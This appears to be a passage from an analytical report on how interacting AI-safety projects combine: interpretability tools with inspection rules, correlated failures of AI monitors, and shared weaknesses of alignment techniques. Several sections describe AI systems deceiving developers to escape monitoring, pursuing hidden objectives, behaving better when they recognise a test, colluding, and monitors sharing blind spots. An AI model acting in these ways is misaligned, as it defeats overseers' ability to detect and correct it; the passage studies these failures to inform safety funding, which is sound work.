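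The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which for three risks runs from 0, when one risk gets everything, to about 1.10, when all three get equal shares. The best allocations had an average entropy of 0.83, while the first group's averaged 1.03.

People also gave too little weight to low chances of survival. The researchers fitted a simple rule with one weight for survival probability and another for addressability. The weights that best matched the optimal allocations were 3.63 and 2.98, while those that best matched the first group's choices were 0.97 and 2.39. The participants responded to addressability about four fifths as strongly as they should have, but to survival probability only about a quarter as strongly.

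People did not seem to have misread the task as maximising the sum of the survival probabilities. With that goal, they should have put everything into the most addressable risk, and Elga and colleagues found that this rule did not fit people's choices well either.

Giving people the multiplying factor did not help. Their allocations still differed from the best ones and correlated at 0.90 with the first group's. The factor may even have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in the other two groups. One of the tests that found no difference between the groups was uninformative because it compared average allocations, and the average share across three risks is always a third. The correlations are better evidence that the descriptions made little difference.

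The experiments don't show that these mistakes would lead to many deaths. In the example with survival chances of 4% and 40%, an even split gives an overall chance of 3.90%, almost the same as the best split's 3.92%. An even split may lower the overall chance more in other tasks, but measuring how evenly participants split the money doesn't show how much survival probability they gave up. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that they studied lay people rather than policymakers, and that the linear returns they assumed are unrealistic in most cases. If each further million bought less than the one before, spreading the money would often be wiser than their solution implies.

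They suggest showing decision makers complete allocations, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time by risk reduction per dollar. They did not test whether people choose better in that format. A funder making small grants can use a simpler correction, which is to multiply each project's reduction in the risk it targets by the probability of surviving all the other risks, assuming the risks are independent. The funder can then compare projects by their cost per microdoom of total risk.

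### When the correction is small

The experimental tasks were much bleaker than most forecasts. In one, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity had less than a 0.08% chance of avoiding them all. In a forum discussion of the paper, Vasco Grilo objected that the real chance of surviving the near term is close to 100%, so reductions in separate risks can be added. In that case, if returns did not diminish, a funder should spend everything on the risk where money buys the largest reduction.

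Elga agreed that the effect matters very little when all the risks are very close to zero, and added that Ord says so too in Appendix D. Grilo replied that the risks need not be that small and 10% is low enough. With two risks of at most 10%, the factors s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are both at least 0.9, and the product of two small reductions is negligible.

Elga answered by calculating how much the choice of risk matters. An increase of x in s<sub>1</sub> raises overall survival by x × s<sub>2</sub>, while the same increase in s<sub>2</sub> raises it by x × s<sub>1</sub>. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the first risk and a 99% chance of surviving the second, an increase for the first gains 10% more than the same increase for the second. If the chance of surviving the first is 80%, it gains about 24% more. He concluded that the base rate makes a modest difference when the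 survival probabilities are above 90%, and Grilo accepted this.

The same calculation shows how the correction grows with the estimate of AI risk. The table assumes one other independent risk of 1%.

| AI risk | Gain from one point off AI risk | Gain from one point off the other risk | Advantage of the AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 points | 0.99 points | none |
| 10% | 0.99 points | 0.90 points | 10% |
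| 20% | 0.99 points | 0.80 points | 24% |
| 50% | 0.99 points | 0.50 points | 98% |
| 90% | 0.99 points | 0.10 points | 890% |

For someone who accepts Ord's estimates, the correction hardly affects the choice between reducing AI risk and reducing other risks. In *The Precipice* he puts the risk from AI at one in ten, out of a total of one in six. If AI risk is independent of the other risks, humanity has about a 93% chance of surviving the others, and cutting AI risk by one percentage point is worth only about 3% more than cutting the rest by one point. Even the 24% advantage at an AI risk of 20% is small compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of a project's effect. At an AI risk of 50% or more, the correction could easily decide which project a funder should choose, because at least half of the futures that a pandemic project saves from a pandemic would still end in an AI catastrophe.

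Grilo's rule of thumb also works better for ranking projects than for adding them up. His calculation has only two risks, but with ten independent risks of 10% each, lowering any one of them by one percentage point raises overall survival by 0.39 points, because humanity has a 39% chance of surviving the other nine. The ranking stays the same because all ten reductions shrink equally. But a funder who lowered each risk by one point and added the reductions would report a gain of 10 points, when overall survival had risen by only about 4.1.

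## Outputs that pay off only together

Projects against separate risks are complements, but for grants of ordinary size the extra gain is negligible. The interpretability tool (T) and the inspection rule (R) complement each other far more strongly, with an interaction of 10 − 2 − 1 = +7 points. The overlap between two barriers is never larger than the smaller of their separate effects, because it counts only futures that either barrier could have saved alone. The interaction between T and R has no such limit, and it exceeds their combined separate effects of 3 points because most of the futures they save are ones that only the two together can save.

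### Complements in larger sets

The interaction formula compares two projects. For larger sets, mathematicians use a property called supermodularity. The joint effect v is supermodular if a project never adds less to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. In symbols, for any set A contained in a set B, and any project i outside B,

v(B and i) − v(B) ≥ v(A and i) − v(A)

If the inequality is always reversed, v is submodular and each project adds less when more of the others are already in place, as with barriers. If the two sides are always equal, the projects are additive.

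The four-project example is neither supermodular nor submodular, because the effect of T rises when some projects arrive and falls when others do.

| Already in place | Fall in risk when T arrives | Effect of T |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% → 18% | 2 points |
| R | 19% → 10% | 9 points |
| C | 10% → 9% | 1 point |
| R and C | 9.5% → 5% | 4.5 points |
| R, C and D | 7.6% → 4% | 3.6 points |

T complements R whether or not containment (C) exists. But containment halves the risk left for T and R to remove, so it halves the value of T, with or without R. A funder who knows that T has complements therefore still can't estimate its value without knowing which other projects are in place.

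Checking projects two at a time can also miss a complement. Suppose a rule, a tool and a staff of trained inspectors together lower the risk by 10 points, but any two of them achieve nothing without the third. Every pair has an interaction of zero, so an evaluator who tested only pairs would predict that all three together achieve nothing. An evaluator who applied the definition of supermodularity would avoid this mistake by also comparing what the inspectors add to the rule alone (nothing) with what they add to the rule and the tool (a 10-point reduction).

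### Telling components from barriers

T and R are components of one barrier, inspection before release. We can tell a barrier from a component by asking whether the project could still stop a threat if nothing else existed. Containment could, unlike a tool that nobody uses.

The inspection barrier stops a dangerous system only if the developer inspects it and the inspection finds the danger. If a is the share of dangerous systems that developers inspect, and b is the share of those in which they find the danger and act on it, then

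share of threats stopped = a × b

This product is enough to generate the figures for T and R. Suppose the risk would be 20.4% if nobody inspected anything, the rule raises a from 20% to 90%, and the tool raises b from 7% to 56%.

| Projects in place | Inspected (a) | Found if inspected (b) | Stopped (a × b) | Remaining risk, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 7% | 1.4% | 20% |
| T | 20% | 56% | 11.2% | 18% |
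| R | 90% | 7% | 6.3% | 19% |
| T and R | 90% | 56% | 50.4% | 10% |

The tool makes the share of threats stopped 8 times larger, and the rule makes it 4.5 times larger. Because the share starts very small, either one alone leaves it fairly small, but together they make it 36 times larger.

More generally, write r<sub>0</sub> for the risk with no inspection at all, and suppose one project raises a by x while another raises b by y. Then

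joint effect = r<sub>0</sub> × (x × b + y × a + x × y)

interaction = r<sub>0</sub> × x × y

For T and R, the interaction is 20.4% × 0.70 × 0.49, or 7 percentage points. The interaction is larger than each separate effect whenever x is larger than a and y is larger than b, that is, when each project more than doubles its own component.

As with two separate risks, the interaction is the product of two improvements. It stays small for separate risks because a probability of survival that begins at 80% or 90% cannot double, but it can be much larger here because a component that begins at 7% can grow eightfold.

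For the same reason, the effects of small improvements to components nearly add up. If one grant raises b by one percentage point and another raises a by one, they avert about 408 and 143 microdooms separately, and their interaction adds only about 20. Using the wrong starting point would cause a larger error. One more point of detection averts 408 microdooms when developers inspect 20% of dangerous systems, but 1,836 when they inspect 90%. An evaluator can therefore add up small grants to components if each estimate uses the right level for the other component. But a new law is rarely a small improvement, because it can change the level for everyone at once.

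### Why a part achieves little alone

A method that nobody has to use reaches only the developers who choose it. Inspection costs money and may delay a release, and a developer who finds a problem has to fix it while competitors carry on. The developers who volunteer may be the careful ones, whose systems need inspection least. If so, T alone covers a smaller share of the danger than of the industry.

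A rule that nobody can check has the opposite problem. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature was considering an AI safety bill, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) proposed requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included cases where, outside a test, a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The 72 hours would begin when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe this had happened. A developer that could not detect deception would therefore have nothing to report, even if its model was deceiving it.

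Many projects depend on more than two parts. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production as a series of tasks in which one mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the O-rings malfunctioned. In the model, a firm's expected output is

E(y) = k<sup>α</sup> × (q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>) × n × B

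Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker for each, and q<sub>i</sub> is the average share of the product's value that remains after task i. k is the firm's capital, α is the exponent that sets how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if everybody performs perfectly. Mistakes by different workers are independent.

The product of the q's is the important part for grants. With ten tasks at 90% each, the product is about 35% of its full value, and at 95% each it is about 60%. Raising just one worker from 90% to 95% adds 1.9 percentage points of full value when the other nine are at 90%, but 3.2 points when they are at 95%. Kremer expresses this as a positive cross derivative, meaning that the gain from improving one task increases with the quality of the others. Firms with excellent workers in every other task will therefore bid the most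 for an excellent worker in the last one.

The formula used earlier to estimate a research grant is a short O-ring chain. It multiplied a 50% chance of an output, a 10% chance that somebody uses it and an effect of 1,000 microdooms if they do, giving 50 microdooms. Raising the chance of an output by ten percentage points adds 10 microdooms, while raising the chance of use by ten points adds 50. Making both changes adds 70, which is 10 more than the sum of their separate effects. A percentage point adds the most at the weakest link because it is the largest proportional improvement there. Improving the stronger links still helps, which would not be true if the result depended only on the weakest link.

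Kremer's model also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers do provide as much effective labour as one excellent worker. Safety work probably contains both kinds. Two interpretability tools that each independently find 30% of dangers find 51% between them. The tools are substitutes for each other, but each complements the inspection rule. A funder who pays for a fifth tool when nobody has to use the first four is adding to the component already in greatest supply.

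### What interpretability could detect in 2025

The 7% and 56% in the example are invented, and real figures would be hard to obtain because researchers have no large collection of AI systems known to be dangerous. They can instead plant a flaw in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim, exploiting errors in the scoring system used in its training. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed.

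The result supports giving inspectors more than an ordinary user's access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. One model and four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Developers have used such methods without any law requiring them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model, describes how researchers looked for the internal activity that occurs when the model recognises that it is being tested. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which the researchers could not have established from its answers alone.

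Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a less encouraging result the same year. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a model's internal activity into features that people can label, did worse than a much simpler statistical probe at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability is unlikely to detect deceptive AI with high reliability, but could be useful as one safeguard among several. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

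Amodei nevertheless opposed a legal mandate at that stage because it was not clear what a law should require of companies. If lawmakers share this view, a better tool would also make them more likely to adopt the rule, which affects how a funder should value the tool in advance.

### What the rules require

The example's rule makes every developer inspect a system before release. The nearest European equivalent is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), so developers can show in other ways that they meet the Act's obligations. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the Commission's enforcement powers were to begin on 2 August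 2026 and include demanding access to models and recalling them.

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for serious risks. The code's examples of methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, but not interpretability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires test methods that minimise deception by the model. This requirement specifies a result and lets developers choose how to achieve it.

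The code is more specific about access. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess a model, unless it is comparably safe to an earlier one or the signatories cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators should have adequate access, for example to the model's activations and gradients, which are internal quantities that interpretability researchers study. For monitoring after release, the code lists access to the most capable version, to a version with the fewest safety measures, and to any reasoning that the models write out. Developers may provide this access through an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers. An evaluator may therefore be allowed to examine a model's internals before release but not be required to.

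The "state-of-the-art" standard could matter more than the list of methods. If an interpretability tool became clearly better than the alternatives at finding some danger, signatories would struggle to meet the standard without it, even if the code were never amended. The rule would then have more effect as the tool improved, much as in the example. The code also commits signatories to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so an inspection that found something serious should affect that decision.

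Illinois relies on audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the final form of Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Act places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 2028 these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls.

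Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works as intended. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must get all the materials it needs. But the auditor checks compliance, and a company can comply without ever inspecting the internals of its models. The auditor can check whether the company carried out such inspections only if the company's framework commits to them. The Act therefore makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon inspections it has volunteered to do, but it does not require every developer to do them.

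The penalties are also modest for companies of this size. A repeated violation costs up to $3 million, which is 0.6% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

According to DLA Piper, Illinois had the only US AI law requiring third-party audits as of July 2026. A draft federal bill would license auditors, and Virginia had told officials to study a similar scheme. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for AI auditors to enrol on a state registry. A registry affects who performs audits and how far the public can trust them, but it does not by itself oblige developers to open their models to inspection.

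The Illinois law also depends on competent auditors. The legislature moved the start of the audits from 2027 in the May draft to 2028. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech, the bill's House sponsor, who was comfortable keeping the audit requirement because he believed small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. If he is wrong about their technical skill, better tools and stricter penalties will not make up for it.

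An evaluator who credits an interpretability grant with the 9 points that T achieves once R exists therefore assumes a rule that neither the EU code nor the Illinois Act contains. The 2 points that T achieves alone would be too low if the code and the Act make developers use the tool more than they otherwise would. A reasonable estimate lies between the two and depends heavily on how regulators interpret the code's standard.

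### How strict the dependence has to be

One could object that projects with no effect until a partner arrives must be rare. Anthropic used interpretability before any law required it. A rule can require a safe outcome without specifying the method, so that it works with whatever tools exist. The recitals of the EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, encourage developers to find other means that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

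The objection is right about strict dependence, but T and R are not strictly dependent, since each achieves something alone. Even partial dependence makes adding their risk reductions inaccurate. The next table keeps the earlier numbers but changes the share of dangerous systems that developers would inspect without a rule. The baseline stays between 19% and 20.4%.

| Inspected voluntarily | T alone | R alone | Both | Interaction |
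|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 1.3 points | 10.3 points | +9.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points | 10.0 points | +7.0 |
| 60% | 6.0 points | 0.4 points | 9.4 points | +3.0 |
| 80% | 8.0 points | 0.1 points | 9.1 points | +1.0 |

Even if developers voluntarily inspected 60% of dangerous systems, an evaluator who added the separate effects of the tool and the rule would miss about a third of their combined effect. At 80%, the evaluator would miss only a ninth, because the tool would reduce risk nearly as much alone as with the rule.

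An outcome rule still needs some method of checking the outcome, because an inspector who cannot detect deception cannot tell whether a developer has minimised it, but the method need not be interpretability. Suppose ordinary behavioural tests already found 40% of dangers and the new tool raised this to 56%. With voluntary inspection back at 20%, the rule alone would lower risk by 5.7 points, the tool alone by 0.7, and both together by 8.7. The interaction would still be positive, at 2.3 points, but the rule would no longer depend on this particular tool to lower risk.

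Whether T and R are strong complements therefore depends mainly on two things a funder can investigate: how many of the most dangerous developers would use the tool unprompted, and how good the next-best method is.

### When a partner makes things worse

One component can also weaken another. A weak inspection may give developers false assurance, so that they relax another safeguard after a system passes. In the example, R without T lowers the risk to 19%, and containment then halves it to 9.5%. But if developers who pass the inspection contain their systems less strictly, so that containment removes only two fifths of the remaining risk, the risk is 11.4%. That is higher than the 10% that containment achieves with no rule.

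With the tool, the rule can lower risk instead of raising it. With T and C in place but no rule, the risk is 9%. If the rule arrives and developers relax containment just as much as before, the risk falls to 10% × 0.6, or 6%. So the rule adds 1.4 percentage points of risk without the tool and removes 3 with it. A funder who supported the rule because of its combined effect with the tool could cause harm if the tool never arrived or worked poorly.

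The Claude Sonnet 4.5 findings suggest that required behavioural tests could give false assurance, since a model may behave well partly because it recognises the test, and then behave worse in use. Illinois audits could mislead in a different way. A finding of substantial compliance means that a company substantially follows its own framework, but a careless reader could take it to mean that the company's models are safe.

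A safety technique can also directly weaken an inspection tool. The European Commission's code directs developers to report the limits of their safety measures, such as when training a model on instances of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify. Such training may improve a model's conduct and still reduce what an inspection can find. An evaluator who added up the separate effects of the training and the inspection would credit the pair with more protection than it provides.

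### A trial that measured an interaction

Researchers cannot randomly assign tools and laws to whole worlds, but they have measured complementarity in other fields. *Inputs, Incentives, and Complementarities in Education* (Mbiti, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in 350 Tanzanian primary schools that compared extra resources, teacher bonuses and the two together. The resources resemble a tool, and the bonuses resemble a reason to use it.

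The researchers assigned 70 schools to receive a grant of about $6 per pupil, with no conditions attached to results. In another 70 schools, teachers of the first three grades could earn about $3 for each pupil who passed a basic test in a subject. A further 70 schools received both programmes, and 140 received neither. The interaction in this design is

(both − neither) − (grant only − neither) − (bonus only − neither)

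After two years, the grants alone had no detectable effect on test scores, and there was some evidence that the bonuses alone helped. In schools with both, scores on tests that did not affect teachers' pay were about 0.23 standard deviations higher than in schools with neither. The joint effect was significantly greater than the sum of the separate effects. A plausible explanation is that the grants paid for materials and the bonuses gave teachers a new reason to use them well.

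If the researchers had tested only the grants, they would have concluded that the money was wasted, which was true only in schools without bonuses. An evaluator could make the same mistake by estimating the value of an interpretability tool from an industry with no inspection rule.

The trial also shows why such evidence is scarce. It needed four groups of schools, and the interaction is harder to measure than a single programme's effect because it combines the averages of all four. With groups of these sizes and equally variable scores, the interaction's standard error is about one and a half times as large. The trial studied basic lessons in Tanzania, so we cannot transfer the size of its finding to AI safety. But it shows that two ordinary programmes can be worth much more together than their separate results suggest, even when neither strictly requires the other.

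AI researchers could run a small version of this test by planting flaws in models. They would give some teams an interpretability tool, some access to a model's internals, some both and some neither, then compare how often each group found the flaw. This would measure how much the gain in detection from having both differs from the sum of the gains from having each alone. It would not show how many developers a law would reach, or what they would do after a bad result.

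### The three structures compared

The formulas for barriers, separate risks and components all come from multiplying probabilities, but the probabilities differ. For barriers, a and b are the shares of the remaining risk that two projects each remove, starting from a baseline risk r. For separate risks, x and y are the increases in two survival probabilities, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>. For components, x and y are the increases in the probabilities that the two parts of one barrier work, which start at q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub>, and r<sub>0</sub> is the risk without that barrier.

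| Structure | Catastrophe occurs if | Joint effect of two projects | Interaction | Sign and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers against one threat | Every barrier fails | r × (a + b − ab) | −r × ab | Negative, and never larger than the smaller separate effect |
| Separate independent risks | Any one of the risks strikes | x × s<sub>2</sub> + y × s<sub>1</sub> + xy | +xy | Positive, and usually tiny for single grants |
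| Components of one barrier | The threat arises and any component fails | r<sub>0</sub> × (x × q<sub>2</sub> + y × q<sub>1</sub> + xy) | +r<sub>0</sub> × xy | Positive, and larger than both separate effects if each project more than doubles its component |

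## When projects fail for the same reasons

The formula for two barriers, r × (a + b − ab), holds only if the barriers fail independently. But safety projects often depend on the same assumption, for example that a dangerous AI system will not hide what it is doing. If that assumption is false, several barriers can fail at once, and an evaluator who multiplies their average failure rates will overestimate how much protection they provide.

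### An easy world and a hard world

Suppose a funder has already paid for a monitor, a program that watches a deployed AI system for signs of harm, and is considering a second from another team. Nobody knows how well dangerous systems will hide their behaviour. To use invented numbers again, suppose each monitor misses 10% of threats in an easy world, where systems hide their behaviour badly, and 90% in a hard world, where they hide it well. The two worlds are equally likely, the baseline risk is 20% in both, and the monitors fail independently within each world.

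Each monitor misses half of threats on average, so the first one lowers the risk from 20% to 10%. If we multiply the averages, both monitors fail 25% of the time and the risk falls to 5%. The correct calculation multiplies within each world first and then averages:

P(both fail) = ½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.41

The risk therefore falls only to 8.2%. The second monitor removes 1.8 percentage points, not 5.

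Suppose there are 1,000 threats, 500 in each world. The first monitor misses 50 of the easy-world threats and 450 of the hard-world ones. The second monitor then faces those 500 threats, nine tenths of them from the hard world, and misses 5 easy-world threats and 405 hard-world ones, or 410 in total. Its failure rate is 50% across all threats but 82% on those that reach it, and 82% is the correct rate to use in the product rule.

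In general, if p and q are the failure rates of two barriers, which vary from world to world,

P(both fail) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q

The covariance is positive if the two rates tend to be high in the same worlds. Here it is 0.16, and adding that to 0.25 gives 0.41. It can also be negative. A barrier that missed 90% of threats in the easy world and 10% in the hard one would fail together with the first monitor only 9% of the time, reducing the risk to 1.8%.

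### Difference can matter more than strength

The funder could instead pay for a cap on the computing power that deployed systems can use. Suppose the cap fails 70% of the time in both worlds. Alone, it would remove 6 points of risk, compared with 10 for a monitor. But if the first monitor is already in place, the cap lowers the risk from 10% to 7%, a reduction of 3 points. A second monitor would remove only 1.8, although the cap is the weaker barrier on average.

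The second monitor stops only 18% of the threats that reach it, so any independent barrier that stops more than that is a better addition. The incident-response team (D) stops a fifth. If it does so in both worlds, adding it after the first monitor would remove 2 points, slightly more than adding the second monitor would, even though the second monitor stops half of all threats on average.

A project is not worth funding just because it fails for different reasons than the others. A barrier that independently stopped only a tenth of threats would remove one point here, less than the second monitor would. If the funder had bought nothing yet, a monitor would be the better purchase.

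The same reasoning applies to improving a project. Suppose one team can cut the second monitor's failure rate in the easy world from 10% to zero, and another can cut its failure rate in the hard world from 90% to 80%. Either change would lower the monitor's average failure rate by five percentage points. But with the first monitor in place, the easy-world improvement removes a further 0.1 percentage points of risk, while the hard-world improvement removes 0.9.

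### Pairs and larger sets

To account for shared failures among three or more barriers, an evaluator needs to know more than how often each pair fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026) proves that two groups of three or more AI models can have the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often all the models in the group are wrong at once. The proof also applies to barriers.

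Chen also describes a simple mixture in which there is some chance that everything fails together, and otherwise each model fails independently. To match the two monitors, suppose there is a 39% chance that every monitor fails, and that otherwise each one independently misses 18% of threats. Each monitor still fails 50% of the time, and both monitors in any pair still fail together 41% of the time. The table shows the remaining risk as the number of monitors grows.

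| Monitors | All failures independent | Easy and hard worlds | A world where every monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.5% | 7.8% |

In the last column, no number of monitors can bring the risk below 7.8%. An evaluator with perfect data on every pair could not tell whether ten monitors would leave a risk of 3.5% or more than twice that.

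### Which alignment techniques share failures

Dung and Mai tried to find out how far this problem affects alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. They compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those judgements with another model's, guided by written rules.
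- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than the supervisor.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
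- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results.

They then asked which of seven conditions each technique was vulnerable to. The first is that developers may refuse to use a safe method if it makes their systems less capable. The others are extreme or sudden gains in capability, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment, a lack of tasks that are easier to judge than to do, and dangerous generalisation from training to new situations. Emergent misalignment is a recently discovered effect in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways.

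| Technique | Cost | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging is hard | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
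| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

A "yes" means Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its feedback comes from people. Dung and Mai say the three overlap because developers add them all to the same standard training process, and because all three rely on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

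Debate and representation engineering overlap much less in what makes them fail. Debate might expose a deceptive system that could fool representation engineering, while representation engineering does not depend on a human judge or on AI systems refusing to collude. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on whether developers can combine them. Combining them may be difficult, since nobody has yet used debate to train a highly capable general-purpose system.

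The two techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are also the ones that developers are least likely to pay for. This can cancel the advantage of having few shared weaknesses. The computing cap in the earlier example removed 3 points, but if developers had only a 50% chance of adopting it, its expected reduction would be 1.5 points, less than the second monitor's 1.8.

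Dung and Mai filled in the table by argument, not experiment. For example, they judged RLHF vulnerable to extreme capability gains because human raters cannot reward true statements if they cannot tell which are true. They filled in some entries by analogy. The first experiments on emergent misalignment mainly used OpenAI models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI trained them with RLAIF, so Dung and Mai inferred that RLAIF would not prevent the effect because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF. Their paper also has a few inconsistencies. For example, they write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it safe from both in the table.

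They call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that neither their list of techniques nor their list of conditions is exhaustive. They deliberately left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training methods.

Even a perfectly accurate table could not supply the 82% used in the monitor example. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so a "yes" could mean a 5% or a 95% chance. Two techniques could also both be vulnerable to deception but be fooled by different deceptive systems. The table is more useful for finding questions to ask about a grant than for calculating the grant's effect.

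### Errors that language models share

Shared failures have been measured better in AI models. Developers often use one model to grade or monitor another, which works badly if both make the same mistakes. Several research groups have compared the errors of different language models, the systems behind chatbots.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and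 design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with similarly capable models from other developers.

Shared errors can weaken oversight. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, that model overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A funder who pays for a second AI monitor built on a similar model may therefore get much less than a second independent check.

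Kim and colleagues also in effect tested the product rule by simulating a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the chance that all of them would reject any given applicant would be 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Shared error explains only part of this, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may really have been unsuitable.

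The relevant figure for barriers is how often every model fails at once, whether or not they give the same wrong answer, because two monitors that miss a threat for different reasons have still both missed it. Chen measured this in June 2026 for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. The best model was wrong on 16.4%, so if three models of that quality failed independently, they would all be wrong on only 0.4%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.1%, less than half the observed rate, as one would expect if some problems are too hard for every model.

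Seventeen problems is a small sample, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8% rather than 5.2%. Some of the 17 may also have errors in their answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

The format of the questions also made a large difference. Each of 79 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%), shared failures that guessing had hidden. A panel of five AI models graded the free-form answers and mostly agreed, but their agreement is weak reassurance because models tend to share mistakes.

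Other researchers express the overlap as an effective number of independent models. If N models make errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is about as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates, each from a different model, were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by the formula even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports that 17 models that answer questions about images were worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test.

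Variety can still help despite these results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote of the 15 did worse than the best model, at 84.3%, because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and outnumbered the ones that were right.

Adding a weak barrier is less risky than adding a weak voter, because one barrier can stop a threat even if all the others miss it. The exception is a weak barrier that raises so many false alarms that people stop responding. Chen found that the majority vote of three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three on a hard test, since the weaker two could outvote it. When Chen combined models of similar quality, a varied group beat repeated attempts by the best model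 by about 2.7 percentage points.

### Three ways to prevent diarrhoea

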